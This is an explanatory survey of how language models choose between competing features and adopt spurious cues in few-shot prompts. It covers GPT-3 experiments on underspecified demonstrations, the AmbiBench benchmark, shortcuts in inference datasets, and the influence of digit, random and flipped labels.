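# Feature bias and reliance on spurious correlations in in-context learning

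## Few-shot prompts and the tasks they leave open

In-context learning means using a language model to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training). For example, someone who wants to sort reviews into two groups can prompt the model with a few labeled reviews and a new one to classify. But a few examples rarely determine a single task. Several properties of the reviews will usually fit the labels, and the model's answers on new reviews depend on which property it follows. That choice reflects both the model's preferences from training, which researchers call feature biases, and irrelevant patterns that happen to appear in the examples, called spurious cues.

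Few-shot prompting became popular in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, though researchers had tried it with GPT-2 in 2019. At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples in the prompt instead and did not change GPT-3's weights. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, since the prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat the fine-tuned systems of the time that also worked without reference documents. Brown and colleagues coined the term "in-context learning", but they left open whether a model learns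 a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it saw in training.

### From examples to a prediction

A few-shot prompt contains a small number of labeled examples, called demonstrations, followed by one new input without a label. A template fixes the wording around the inputs and labels, and a label word stands for each class. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used a very plain format: "Input:", the text, "Label:", and then "0" or "1". Many prompts also open with an instruction, but the examples can be used without one.

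The prompt breaks off after the last "Label:". At that point the model does what it does with any text, which is to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The experimenter looks up the probabilities of the label words, ignores all the others, and takes the higher one as the prediction. In symbols,

$$f(x_{\text{test}}; D) = \arg\max_{y}\; p_\theta\big(v(y) \mid c(D, x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

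where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $c$ joins them and the new input into a prompt, $v(y)$ is the label word for class $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability. If "1" gets 0.6 and "0" gets 0.3, the prediction is 1, and the remaining 0.1, spread over the rest of the vocabulary, plays no part.

The probability of a label made of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a long label tends to score lower than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Brown and colleagues mostly corrected for this by comparing likelihood per token. On three datasets they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which removes the advantage of answers that are common whatever the question. For tasks with two classes, they preferred meaningful names, such as "True" and "False", to 0 and 1, and such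 names also give the model a hint about the task.

No step of this procedure tells the model what the labels mean. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on in-context learning, the model has to work out from the prompt what kind of text the inputs are, what the possible outputs are, how inputs map to outputs, and what the format is. The post illustrates this with two prompts, one asking for the sentiment of financial news and the other for the topic of general news. When a single prompt fits more than one task, it is unclear which one the model should do.

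### Two rules that fit the same examples

Si and colleagues built such a prompt from film and restaurant reviews. A small version of it might hold these four demonstrations:

| Review | Sentiment | Topic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is superb and the ending moved me. | positive | film | 1 |
| A funny, beautifully shot picture. | positive | film | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter rude. | negative | restaurant | 0 |
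| Overpriced pasta, and we waited an hour. | negative | restaurant | 0 |

The prompt includes only the first and last columns. The sentiment rule "1 for praise, 0 for complaint" and the topic rule "1 for films, 0 for restaurants" both fit all four labels. For the new input, "The noodles were wonderful," the sentiment rule gives 1 and the topic rule gives 0. A person who had seen only these four reviews would have no grounds for calling either answer a mistake.

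A feature here is any property of the input that could decide the label. It is a function $h$ that maps a text to 0 or 1, with $h_1$ for sentiment and $h_2$ for topic. A prompt is underspecified when its demonstrations fit two or more features equally well, so that $y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$ for every demonstration $(x, y)$. Features need not be about meaning, and Si and colleagues also tested a review's length, its final punctuation mark, and whether it contains a word in capitals or the word "food".

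Whether more examples resolve the ambiguity depends on which examples are added. A fifth glowing film review with the label 1 favours neither rule, because both predicted that label, and the same is true of a fiftieth. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) state in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* that more examples gradually single out the right feature only if the candidate features are sufficiently decorrelated, meaning that they do not always occur together. For comparison with real models, they defined an ideal learner, which performs at chance until the examples rule out the rival feature and answers perfectly from then on. If it saw only good reviews of films and bad reviews of restaurants, it would stay at chance however many it was given.

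Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, measured this using arithmetic instead of reviews. The hidden task was addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers modulo 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so examples drawn only from that pair provided no evidence about the task, however many the prompt held. An example on which the three operations give different answers raised the log-odds of addition over either alternative by 5.41 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 200. Even when only a quarter of the examples were informative in this way, an ideal learner's remaining doubt about the task fell from 50% after one example to under 8% after eight.

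Results on working models are less consistent. Tong and colleagues also gave two of Alibaba's Qwen models tasks whose answers were the names of sports or of people, with demonstrations drawn either from an ambiguous pool or from a pool that identified the rule. On the sports task, the larger model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 26.5% with two ambiguous demonstrations and 20.2% with eight. With identifying demonstrations, its score rose from 42.1% to 60.2%. But on the people task, the smaller model improved even with ambiguous demonstrations, from 73.5% to 82.0%, and the larger one got worse with identifying ones, from 94.0% to 84.5%. The ambiguous pool for that task still gave some evidence about the rule, though weaker, so some improvement is unsurprising. In every comparison, identifying demonstrations beat the same number of ambiguous ones.

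Examples often make the task clear. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the unfinished sentence "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise". If the prompt first gives Tesla as an inventor, Newton as a mathematician and Curie as a chemist, only an occupation continues the pattern. Those completions show what kind of answer the user wants. The film and restaurant prompt leaves this open because the digits 0 and 1 don't show it, at least on their face, and nothing else in the prompt does.

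Instructions can fall short in a similar way. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examines 60 requirements that users leave out of their instructions across three tasks, and finds that models often guess the missing requirement, but inconsistently. Stating every requirement in one prompt made performance worse because the models handled long, complex instructions poorly. Adding more examples to a few-shot prompt also has drawbacks.

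Si and colleagues argue that if the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt cannot decide between two features, in-context learning succeeds only when the model is already biased towards the intended one or something else in the prompt steers it there. They gave the limited prompt length of the time as one reason users could not just supply more data. Longer prompts have since eased that limit, but they help only if the user has examples that distinguish the features.

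### Preference between features, and uptake of a stray cue

Two different questions hide in all this, and experimenters need different prompts to answer them.

When the demonstrations support sentiment and topic equally, a model may still consistently prefer one of them. This preference is a feature bias. It helps when it matches the task, and it is not an error in itself, since the user might have meant either. In tests from January 2023, GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. People have such biases too. Tamkin and colleagues showed human participants two labelled sentences that fitted two rules equally well, with the name of the deciding feature removed from the instruction. Participants mostly scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, but they scored 100% when the deciding feature was negation, apparently because they took it to be the point of the task.

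The other question is how susceptible a model is to spurious cues, which are features that accompany a label in the demonstrations but are not part of the intended task. The experimenter chooses that task in advance, say sentiment classification, and tests how readily the model adopts the cue. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) inserted a neutral word or sentence into the inputs of one class, so that the model could reach that label through either the meaning of the text or the inserted words.

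Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the user wants. In the film and restaurant prompt, topic is a spurious cue if the user wants sentiment, and vice versa. Feature bias and reliance on spurious correlations overlap when a word is planted in every demonstration of one class and in none of the other. The prompt is then underspecified, and the model's bias between word and meaning matters a great deal. If the cue appears in only some of the demonstrations of a class, the intended feature explains more of the labels than the cue does. A preference between equally good rules cannot explain why a model would still follow the cue.

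In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings to any prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the demonstrations. The instinctive group is broader than feature bias, since it includes preferences for certain label words and for answers in certain positions. Song, Li and colleagues also suspect that instinctive shortcuts make acquired ones easier to pick up. That seems likely, because a cue is easier to learn when it resembles something the model already attends to.

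A prompt can contain a spurious cue by chance. If half of all reviews have a property unrelated to the label, such as being longer than the median, the chance that it matches the label on all of four demonstrations is 1 in 16. Among 50 independent properties like this, about three will match perfectly by luck. With sixteen demonstrations, the chance for each property falls to 1 in 65,536, so adding more examples of the same kind makes such accidental matches less likely. It doesn't remove the match between topic and label in the film and restaurant prompt, which comes from how someone collected the reviews. A user can add a favourable restaurant review with the label 1, but has no reason to do so without first noticing the problem.

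### Shortcuts in trained classifiers

Researchers knew about shortcuts well before few-shot prompting, mostly from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis. It must label the hypothesis an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise ("There are animals outdoors"), neutral if it might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick"), or a contradiction if it is definitely not true ("The pets are sitting on a couch").

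Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise, yet it labelled about 67% of one standard dataset (SNLI) and 53% of another (MultiNLI) correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives roughly 35%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used a negation to produce a contradiction, so words like "nobody" and "never" predicted that label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though it contains the same words. MultiNLI's training data held 2,158 cases that supported the rule "same words, therefore entailment" and only 261 that contradicted it. Four classifiers trained on that data, including Google's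 BERT, mostly scored under 10% on cases where the rule fails, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those classifiers learned their shortcuts as training on thousands of sentence pairs adjusted their weights, and McCoy and colleagues could weaken the shortcuts by adding counterexamples to the training data. A few-shot prompt doesn't change the weights. Brown and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a model that never trains on a large, narrow dataset has less chance to learn that dataset's quirks. That argument is sound, but shortcuts can also come from preferences the model formed in its earlier training or from a pattern in the prompt itself. To Tang and colleagues' knowledge, nobody had studied shortcuts from the prompt before them. Users can remove a pattern in the prompt by rewriting it, but the model's preferences will still affect the next prompt.

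## Measuring which of two features a model follows

A model's outputs don't show which of two features it follows when both predict the same label, as sentiment and topic do in the film and restaurant prompt. Si and colleagues therefore used demonstrations in which the two features agreed and test inputs in which they disagreed.

### The test, step by step

The researchers started from labeled datasets and used the labeled property as the first feature, $h_1$. For IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews, this was sentiment. They called $h_1$ the default feature, though nothing in the prompt marks it as correct. The competing feature, $h_2$, came from information stored with the dataset or from a rule that a short program can check, such as whether a review ends in an exclamation mark or a full stop.

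For each pair of features, Si and colleagues drew 16 demonstrations at random. Both features equalled 1 on eight of them and 0 on the other eight, so the two rules fitted equally well and neither label was more common. The prompt had no instruction, and the labels were the digits 0 and 1. The model then labelled 1,200 new inputs on which the features disagreed. Half had $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, like a good review of a restaurant, and half had the reverse, like a bad review of a film. They did this with three sets of demonstrations and averaged the scores.

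In few-shot prompting, the order of the demonstrations is known to affect a model's answers, and models tend to favour some label words whatever the input. Either effect could have distorted the result. Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations to deal with order effects, and used calibration, which rescales the label probabilities, to remove any standing preference for 0 or 1. The balanced test set gives some further protection, because a model that always answered "1" would match each feature on exactly half of the inputs.

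The score for a feature $h$ is its h-accuracy, the share of these test inputs on which the model's label $f(x)$ equals the value of the feature:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum just counts matches. Here are ten invented test inputs with invented model answers, for a prompt in which 1 went with favourable film reviews and 0 with unfavourable restaurant reviews:

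| Test input | Sentiment ($h_1$) | Topic ($h_2$) | Model's label | Feature matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dumplings in town. | 1 | 0 | 1 | sentiment |
| Friendly staff and a perfect curry. | 1 | 0 | 1 | sentiment |
| I would go back for the bread alone. | 1 | 0 | 0 | topic |
| Fresh fish at a fair price. | 1 | 0 | 1 | sentiment |
| Great coffee, lovely terrace. | 1 | 0 | 1 | sentiment |
| The plot made no sense. | 0 | 1 | 0 | sentiment |
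| Two dull hours and a silly twist. | 0 | 1 | 0 | sentiment |
| Wooden acting from the whole cast. | 0 | 1 | 0 | sentiment |
| A sequel nobody needed. | 0 | 1 | 1 | topic |
| Bad script, worse songs. | 0 | 1 | 0 | sentiment |

The model matches sentiment on eight inputs and topic on two, so its $h_1$-accuracy is 0.8 and its $h_2$-accuracy is 0.2. The difference, 0.6, is its feature bias towards sentiment. The two scores add up to 1 because there are only two labels and the features disagree on every input, so any answer matches exactly one of them. Si and colleagues note that the method also works with three or more classes, but then an answer could match neither feature.

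A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret than a high or low one. It could come from a model that guesses, one that always gives the same label, or one that follows sentiment on some reviews and topic on others. The averages also cover only three draws of the 16 demonstrations, which give only a rough idea of how much the choice of demonstrations affects the score. That choice may matter more than the choice of test inputs, which contributes a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points with 1,200 inputs.

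### Results for two GPT-3 models

Si and colleagues ran the test in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained davinci, a base model, only to predict text, and had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions. Smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks like natural language inference, so there was little point in measuring which feature they followed.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs on which each model followed the default feature. On the rest it followed the rival.

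| Default feature | Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | domain (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| | length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| | words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| | a single word ("food" or "nice") | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Entailment | genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| | hypothesis length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | negation in the hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
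| | word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a question | question word | 39.8 | 79.7 |
| | word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| | question structure | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| | passage length | 37.8 | 74.6 |
| Toxicity | gender or sexuality | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| | race | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| | religion | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| | length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |

Both models rarely followed the surface features of reviews. When the demonstrations supported sentiment and final punctuation equally, davinci followed punctuation on 1.7% of the test inputs and text-davinci-002 on 0.9%. The labels may partly explain this, since a 1 can look like a good rating and a 0 like a bad one.

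The exception was domain, the film-or-restaurant choice from the earlier example, which Si and colleagues used to introduce their method. In their illustration, the model is labelled only as GPT-3 and chooses sentiment 92.4% of the time and domain 7.6%, but these figures are for text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version. The base model was close to even, choosing sentiment 56.1% of the time and domain 43.9%. The claim that GPT-3 strongly prefers sentiment to domain is therefore true only of the instruction-tuned version, though both versions prefer sentiment to features such as punctuation and length.

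The two models differed far more on natural language inference. Si and colleagues used MultiNLI and merged its "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into one class, so the default feature was whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They tested this against other features, including the genre of the text. With government documents in one class and fiction in the other, davinci followed genre on 87.9% of the test inputs and text-davinci-002 on 28.7%. With telephone conversations instead of fiction, the figures were 89.1% and 39.5%. The base model, davinci, also followed word overlap more often than entailment, by 69.5% to 30.5%. McCoy and colleagues found the same shortcut in classifiers trained on MultiNLI, but here it appeared after only 16 examples in a prompt.

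On this dataset, davinci followed genre and overlap more often than entailment. It followed hypothesis length about as often as entailment, and negation slightly less often. Si and colleagues' summary that davinci tends to prefer the shallow features fits genre and overlap, but not hypothesis length or negation.

The question-answering results were more regular. They came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the default feature was whether the answer is yes. The four competing features included whether the question begins with a form of "be" or a form of "do", and whether every word of the question also appears in the passage. Davinci followed each competing feature more often than the answer, though never by more than about two to one. Text-davinci-002 followed the answer more often in all four comparisons.

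A model may score low for entailment because it cannot tell whether one sentence entails another, rather than because it prefers a different feature. Genre is much easier to recognise. Davinci seems to have had this problem. It followed entailment on just 53.2% of the test inputs, averaged over the rival features, even when Si and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that only entailment could explain. For this dataset, h-accuracy therefore measures a mixture of preference and ability. The sentiment results are easier to trust in this respect, since both models could obviously recognise sentiment. A person or a computer can easily spot a rival feature such as an exclamation mark, but it is less certain that the models could, and Si and colleagues suspect that features such as overlap are hard for them to recognise.

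The models showed no clear overall preference between toxicity and its rival features. The inputs were online comments from the CivilComments dataset, and most of the rivals were groups of people mentioned in the comments, such as women or men, or Muslims or Christians. On average, davinci followed toxicity on 45.8% of the test inputs and text-davinci-002 on 45.9%, but the results varied by rival. Davinci followed length on 63.4% and capital letters on 67.6%, about as strong as some of the preferences that Si and colleagues count as real on BoolQ. Text-davinci-002 followed religion on 58.0%. Si and colleagues warn against concluding from one dataset that these models have no bias towards protected attributes such as race or religion, and the difficulty of interpreting scores near 50% is another reason for caution.

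### What the two models' differences can show

Averaged over the rival features, text-davinci-002 followed the default on 66.1% of MultiNLI inputs and 73.4% of BoolQ inputs, compared with 31.9% and 38.2% for davinci. Both models saw the same kind of demonstrations, so the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that feature bias depends on the model and that results from one version of GPT-3 do not apply to another.

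Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, which would make the usual reading of a pair of sentences or a question more familiar to it. But text-davinci-002 and davinci also differ in their pretraining data, the text from which they first learned to predict words. They may also differ in size, since Tamkin and colleagues note that OpenAI never released the parameter counts of its feedback-trained models. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning would require testing one base model before and after that training, and Si and colleagues had no such pair.

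Even a clean comparison would not show whether the extra training changes which feature a model prefers or makes the model better at recognising entailment, so that it can act on a preference it already had. Better ability is a less likely explanation for the change on the domain pair, where the rate of following sentiment rose from 56.1% to 92.4%, because davinci followed sentiment on more than 90% of inputs against every other rival feature. That change looks like a change of preference, though its cause is uncertain.

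### Finding the intended feature: AmbiBench

Si and colleagues used demonstrations that never separate the two features, so they could measure which one a model follows when the prompt leaves the choice open. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a model follows the intended feature once an instruction or further examples identify it. They built a benchmark called AmbiBench, with sentences made from templates so that they could control exactly how ambiguous each prompt was.

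AmbiBench has six features in three pairs, and every sentence has one value of each feature in its pair. In the first pair, a sentence mentions either a human or an animal, and either an indoor or an outdoor place, as in "The duck is in the canyon". The second pair combines the gender of a pronoun with whether a person is a religious leader, as in "She is in the museum with the rabbi". The third combines proper nouns with negation. For each prompt, Tamkin and colleagues randomly chose which feature in the pair decided the label, X or Y, and which of its values went with X. Randomising the labels is an advantage over the design of Si and colleagues, in which favourable reviews always had the label 1.

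In Tamkin and colleagues' first experiment, each prompt contained two labelled sentences, one from each class, whose labels were consistent with either feature. The model or person then had to label a third sentence, for which the two features implied different labels. The instruction either named the deciding feature ("Output 'X' if the sentence contains a proper noun and 'Y' otherwise") or replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. The researchers recruited the human participants through the survey platform Prolific and gave each person only one prompt, so that no one could learn from earlier prompts.

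When the instruction named the feature, people scored 100% on five of the six features. Text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close to human performance, and every other model did fairly poorly. Those other models included davinci and the similarly sized Jurassic-1 Jumbo from AI21 Studio, neither of which was trained on human feedback. They also included smaller OpenAI models that were trained on human feedback.

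The human scores are imprecise because the samples were small. Only 33 people saw the informative instruction, five or six per feature, and 51 saw the instruction that withheld the feature. The perfect human score on negation in the second condition comes from about eight or nine people, too few to show how strong or how general a bias towards negation is.

### Learning from twenty examples

In the second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues never stated the category, so participants and models had to infer it from the examples. Each participant saw 20 sentences one at a time, guessed the label of each and then learned the correct one. The models received the same 20 sentences in a single prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability that the models assigned to the correct label at each position.

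Here the two features varied independently, so the task soon stopped being ambiguous. The first example cannot separate the features, because the learner does not yet know which value goes with X. Each later example has an even chance of separating them. After five labelled examples, the task is still ambiguous in only 1 case in 16, and the ideal learner that Tamkin and colleagues used for comparison would average about 97% accuracy.

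The models and the people all fell well short of that. Text-davinci-002 was the best language model and did significantly better than the 96 participants, who scored about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, a smaller OpenAI base model. Tamkin and colleagues found no sign that the participants were careless or bots. Most spent between four and eight minutes on the task and didn't appear to guess at random. But Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the result superhuman, because the participants all came from one online platform and may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences. In slides for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, Tamkin called the best models "comparable to humans".

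These scores are not h-accuracies, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Si and colleagues. In the 20-example test, the two features give the same label on half of the sentences. A model that followed the wrong feature would therefore still be right about half the time, and one that always followed the same feature of a pair would average around 75% without learning from the examples which feature mattered. A model succeeds in AmbiBench by moving towards whichever feature the examples support, and a strong feature bias would hinder this half the time.

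Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model needs both large size and training on human feedback to match people. The instruction experiment supports this well, since large models without feedback training and small models with it both did badly. The 20-example results are more mixed. Curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, consistently beat davinci, which is about 26 times larger, and feedback training made performance worse at curie's size but much better at davinci's. Since OpenAI had not released the sizes or full training data of its feedback-trained models, the conclusion about size depends partly on OpenAI's naming scheme, which gives larger models names later in the alphabet. Davinci also caught up with text-davinci-002 after a little fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts, so the content of the training data may explain more of the gap than whether a model was trained on human feedback.

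### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model which feature it follows is simpler than using test inputs that separate the features, but for now the test inputs are more dependable. Tamkin and colleagues tried asking, by adding a question about the withheld category after the twentieth example. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could sometimes name the right feature, mostly when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but struggled with the other four even though they labelled the sentences well. The check was small, with 10 answers per feature from the first model and 20 from the second. Later work on a stronger model points the same way. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares GPT-4 with people at inferring rules from labelled examples, and notes that the rule GPT-4 described was not guaranteed to closely match the way it classified.

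The method also works outside classification. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two example requests to create an Amazon cloud storage area for a named person, each with the matching command. Both names were Japanese and both commands placed the storage in a Japanese data region, so the user might have wanted that region for everyone or a region that suited each person's name. For new names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding an example that used the Japanese region for a name of the same origin as the new one nearly eliminated the switching for that group. A user could easily miss a mistake like this in a long command with many settings.

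### Tests on newer models

Searches in October 2026 found no repetition of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Recent papers address related questions. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) shows that language models can learn to use input length as a cue from demonstrations. Length is one of the competing cues that Si and colleagues tested, but the 2025 paper measures how far a model adopts it, not whether the model would choose it over an equally good alternative. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the preference for sentiment over surface features as a finding about GPT models, but it studies mathematical functions.

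Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, ran sentiment tests on current open models, including ones from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4 families, but they attached an instruction naming sentiment analysis to every example so that the models would know the task. That removes the ambiguity that a test of feature bias needs. We therefore don't know whether a model from 2026 would favor sentiment over topic, as text-davinci-002 did, or show as little preference as davinci. Researchers could run the test used on those two models, with the same 16 demonstrations and 1,200 inputs, on any model whose label probabilities are available.

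## How number labels and other label words are read as sentiment

In their main test, Si and colleagues labelled every favourable review in the prompt 1 and every unfavourable one 0. People often use the digits this way, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the association. If it did, part of the measured preference for sentiment comes from the digits and would shrink with other labels.

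A similar claim is that numbers inside a review, such as a star rating or a price, sway a model's judgement of its sentiment. This claim and the one about number labels need separate evidence, because the experimenter chooses the label digits and could have chosen others, whereas a number inside a review is part of the text the model has to judge.

### Whether a model takes 1 to mean positive

There is limited direct evidence that models read number labels as sentiment. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried digits as meaningless labels, but found that "0" tends to be associated with negative sentiment. They don't report how strong this association is. To cancel it out, they randomly reassigned digits to classes for each prompt.

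In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI Codex model, with 16 demonstrations per class. They used 0 for negative and 1 for positive in one version and reversed the digits in the other. On most of their tasks, accuracy changed little between the two versions. They acknowledge that 0 is often associated with "negative" and 1 with "positive", but call the effect insignificant because reversing the digits did not always reduce accuracy as much as swapping the words "positive" and "negative".

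That is a weak test here, because an effect can be smaller than the effect of swapping the words and still decide between two rules that fit equally well. The model also had 32 demonstrations from which to learn the reversed digits, and the prompt did not deliberately offer a second rule.

Two of Si and colleagues' results limit how much the digits can explain. Davinci was given the same digits as text-davinci-002 but was split almost evenly between sentiment and topic. When only topic could explain the labels in half of the demonstrations, text-davinci-002 went from following sentiment on 92.4% of inputs to following topic on 99.3%, with the digits unchanged. So the digits do not force a model to use sentiment, though they could still have led it to do so when the demonstrations favoured neither feature.

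The toxicity results don't clearly show that the models read digits as sentiment. Neither model showed an overall preference for toxicity, which could be because 1, which usually marks something good, stood for toxic comments. But text-davinci-002 may have been poor at judging toxicity in these comments, since it followed toxicity on only 60.1% of the test inputs even with an instruction that defined 1 as toxic.

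### A control for the meaning of the digits

Si and colleagues' appendix lists the label words, instructions and template explanations they used. In every listed version where the feature is sentiment, 1 stands for positive.

Calibration and a balanced test set don't stop a model from reading digit labels as sentiment ratings. Calibration removes a preference for one digit that is the same for every review, but here the model prefers 1 for praise and 0 for complaint. Even on a balanced test set, a model that ignored the demonstrations and used the digits as ratings would match the sentiment of every input.

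A better control repeats the test with the digits reversed, so that favourable film reviews are labelled 0 and unfavourable restaurant reviews are labelled 1. For a favourable restaurant review, the sentiment rule now gives 0 and the topic rule gives 1. A model that relies on sentiment rather than topic, and has learned the digits from the prompt, answers 0, while a model that associates 1 with praise answers 1, which now counts as following topic.

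Suppose that the preference for sentiment adds $s$ percentage points to a score of 50, and that the meaning of the digits adds $d$ points under the usual assignment and subtracts $d$ under the reversed one. Then

$$A_{\text{usual}} = 50 + s + d, \qquad A_{\text{reversed}} = 50 + s - d$$

so $s$ is the average of the two scores minus 50, and $d$ is half the difference between them. If a model followed sentiment on 92% of inputs with the usual digits and 84% with the reversed ones, $s$ would be 38 and $d$ only 4. If the second score were 50%, both would be 21, and the digits would account for half of the apparent preference. (These scores are invented, and the assumption of equal and opposite effects is only approximate, since no score can exceed 100%.)

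Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" would also work, as long as the experimenter swaps them at random between prompts in case the model associates one of them with praise. Random assignment cancels such an association on average, but the experimenter has to report the scores for the two assignments separately to show how strong it is. Tamkin and colleagues randomised their labels, X and Y, but none of the features in AmbiBench is sentiment, so their results don't show whether models read such labels as sentiment.

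### Numbers inside the review

There is much less evidence that numbers in the input sway sentiment predictions. Si and colleagues did not include numerals among the features they tested against sentiment. Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues varied the labels but did not add ratings or prices to the reviews as cues, so none of these experiments is a few-shot test of the claim.

Models encode how large a number is. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear predictors on the models' hidden states, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. In Mistral-7B, a predictor recovered the size of a numeral with a median error of about 2.3% in artificial sentences and 19% in scientific papers. Other predictors identified the larger of two numbers more than 90% of the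 time.

But the models often failed to use this information. When asked which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation, they answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues caution that such predictors show what information a model represents, but not whether the model uses it. The researchers did not study units, context or sentiment. Their results make it possible that numerals affect sentiment, but give no reason to expect an effect of a particular size or direction.

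A direct test would give a model demonstrations in which numbers are unrelated to the labels, then change only the number in a review. A changed answer would mean different things for different kinds of number. "2 out of 10" expresses an opinion, so a model is right to use it. A price is more ambiguous, because a high one may be a complaint or a sign of quality. A table number or a date should make no difference, so a model whose answer changed with it would be relying on something irrelevant.

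### Random labels

Label words such as "positive" carry more information than digits. They name the classes, so the model can infer the task from them, and it already associates them with certain kinds of text. It can therefore do well even if it learns nothing from how labels are paired with demonstrations.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each demonstration a label drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

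Replacing the labels with random English words hurt performance more than replacing them with random labels from the correct set. The further drop was 5 to 16 points with the usual method, in which the model predicts a label from an input. It was at most 2 points with a reversed method, which scores how probable the input is given each label, probably because that method never has to produce the label. For these models, seeing the right set of labels mattered more than seeing each example with its correct label.

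Some of this insensitivity is not very surprising. With the usual method, several of the models did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not make them worse. Min and colleagues could afford to test GPT-3 on only six datasets. GPT-J, another of the models, lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

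*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply by Yoo and colleagues, used new measures of how much correctly pairing inputs with labels contributes, and found that the insensitivity to labels does not hold in all experimental settings. The correction is reasonable, since an average over many models and datasets can hide cases where correct labels matter a great deal.

Random labels also cannot show whether a model could follow a rule that differs from the label words' usual meanings, because testing this requires a prompt that contains such a rule. If half of the favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and half "positive", the demonstrations support no rule, and a model has little choice but to fall back on what the words usually mean.

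### Flipped and unrelated labels

Wei and colleagues gave the model a consistent rule by swapping the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They used six two-class tasks, with up to 32 demonstrations and 100 test inputs per task, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would score 0%, one that ignored them would score as well as it did before the swap, and one that guessed would score about 50%.

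Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly adopted the flipped meanings. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, which range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance. With flipped labels, the largest of these models stopped relying on the usual meanings but did not adopt the opposite ones.

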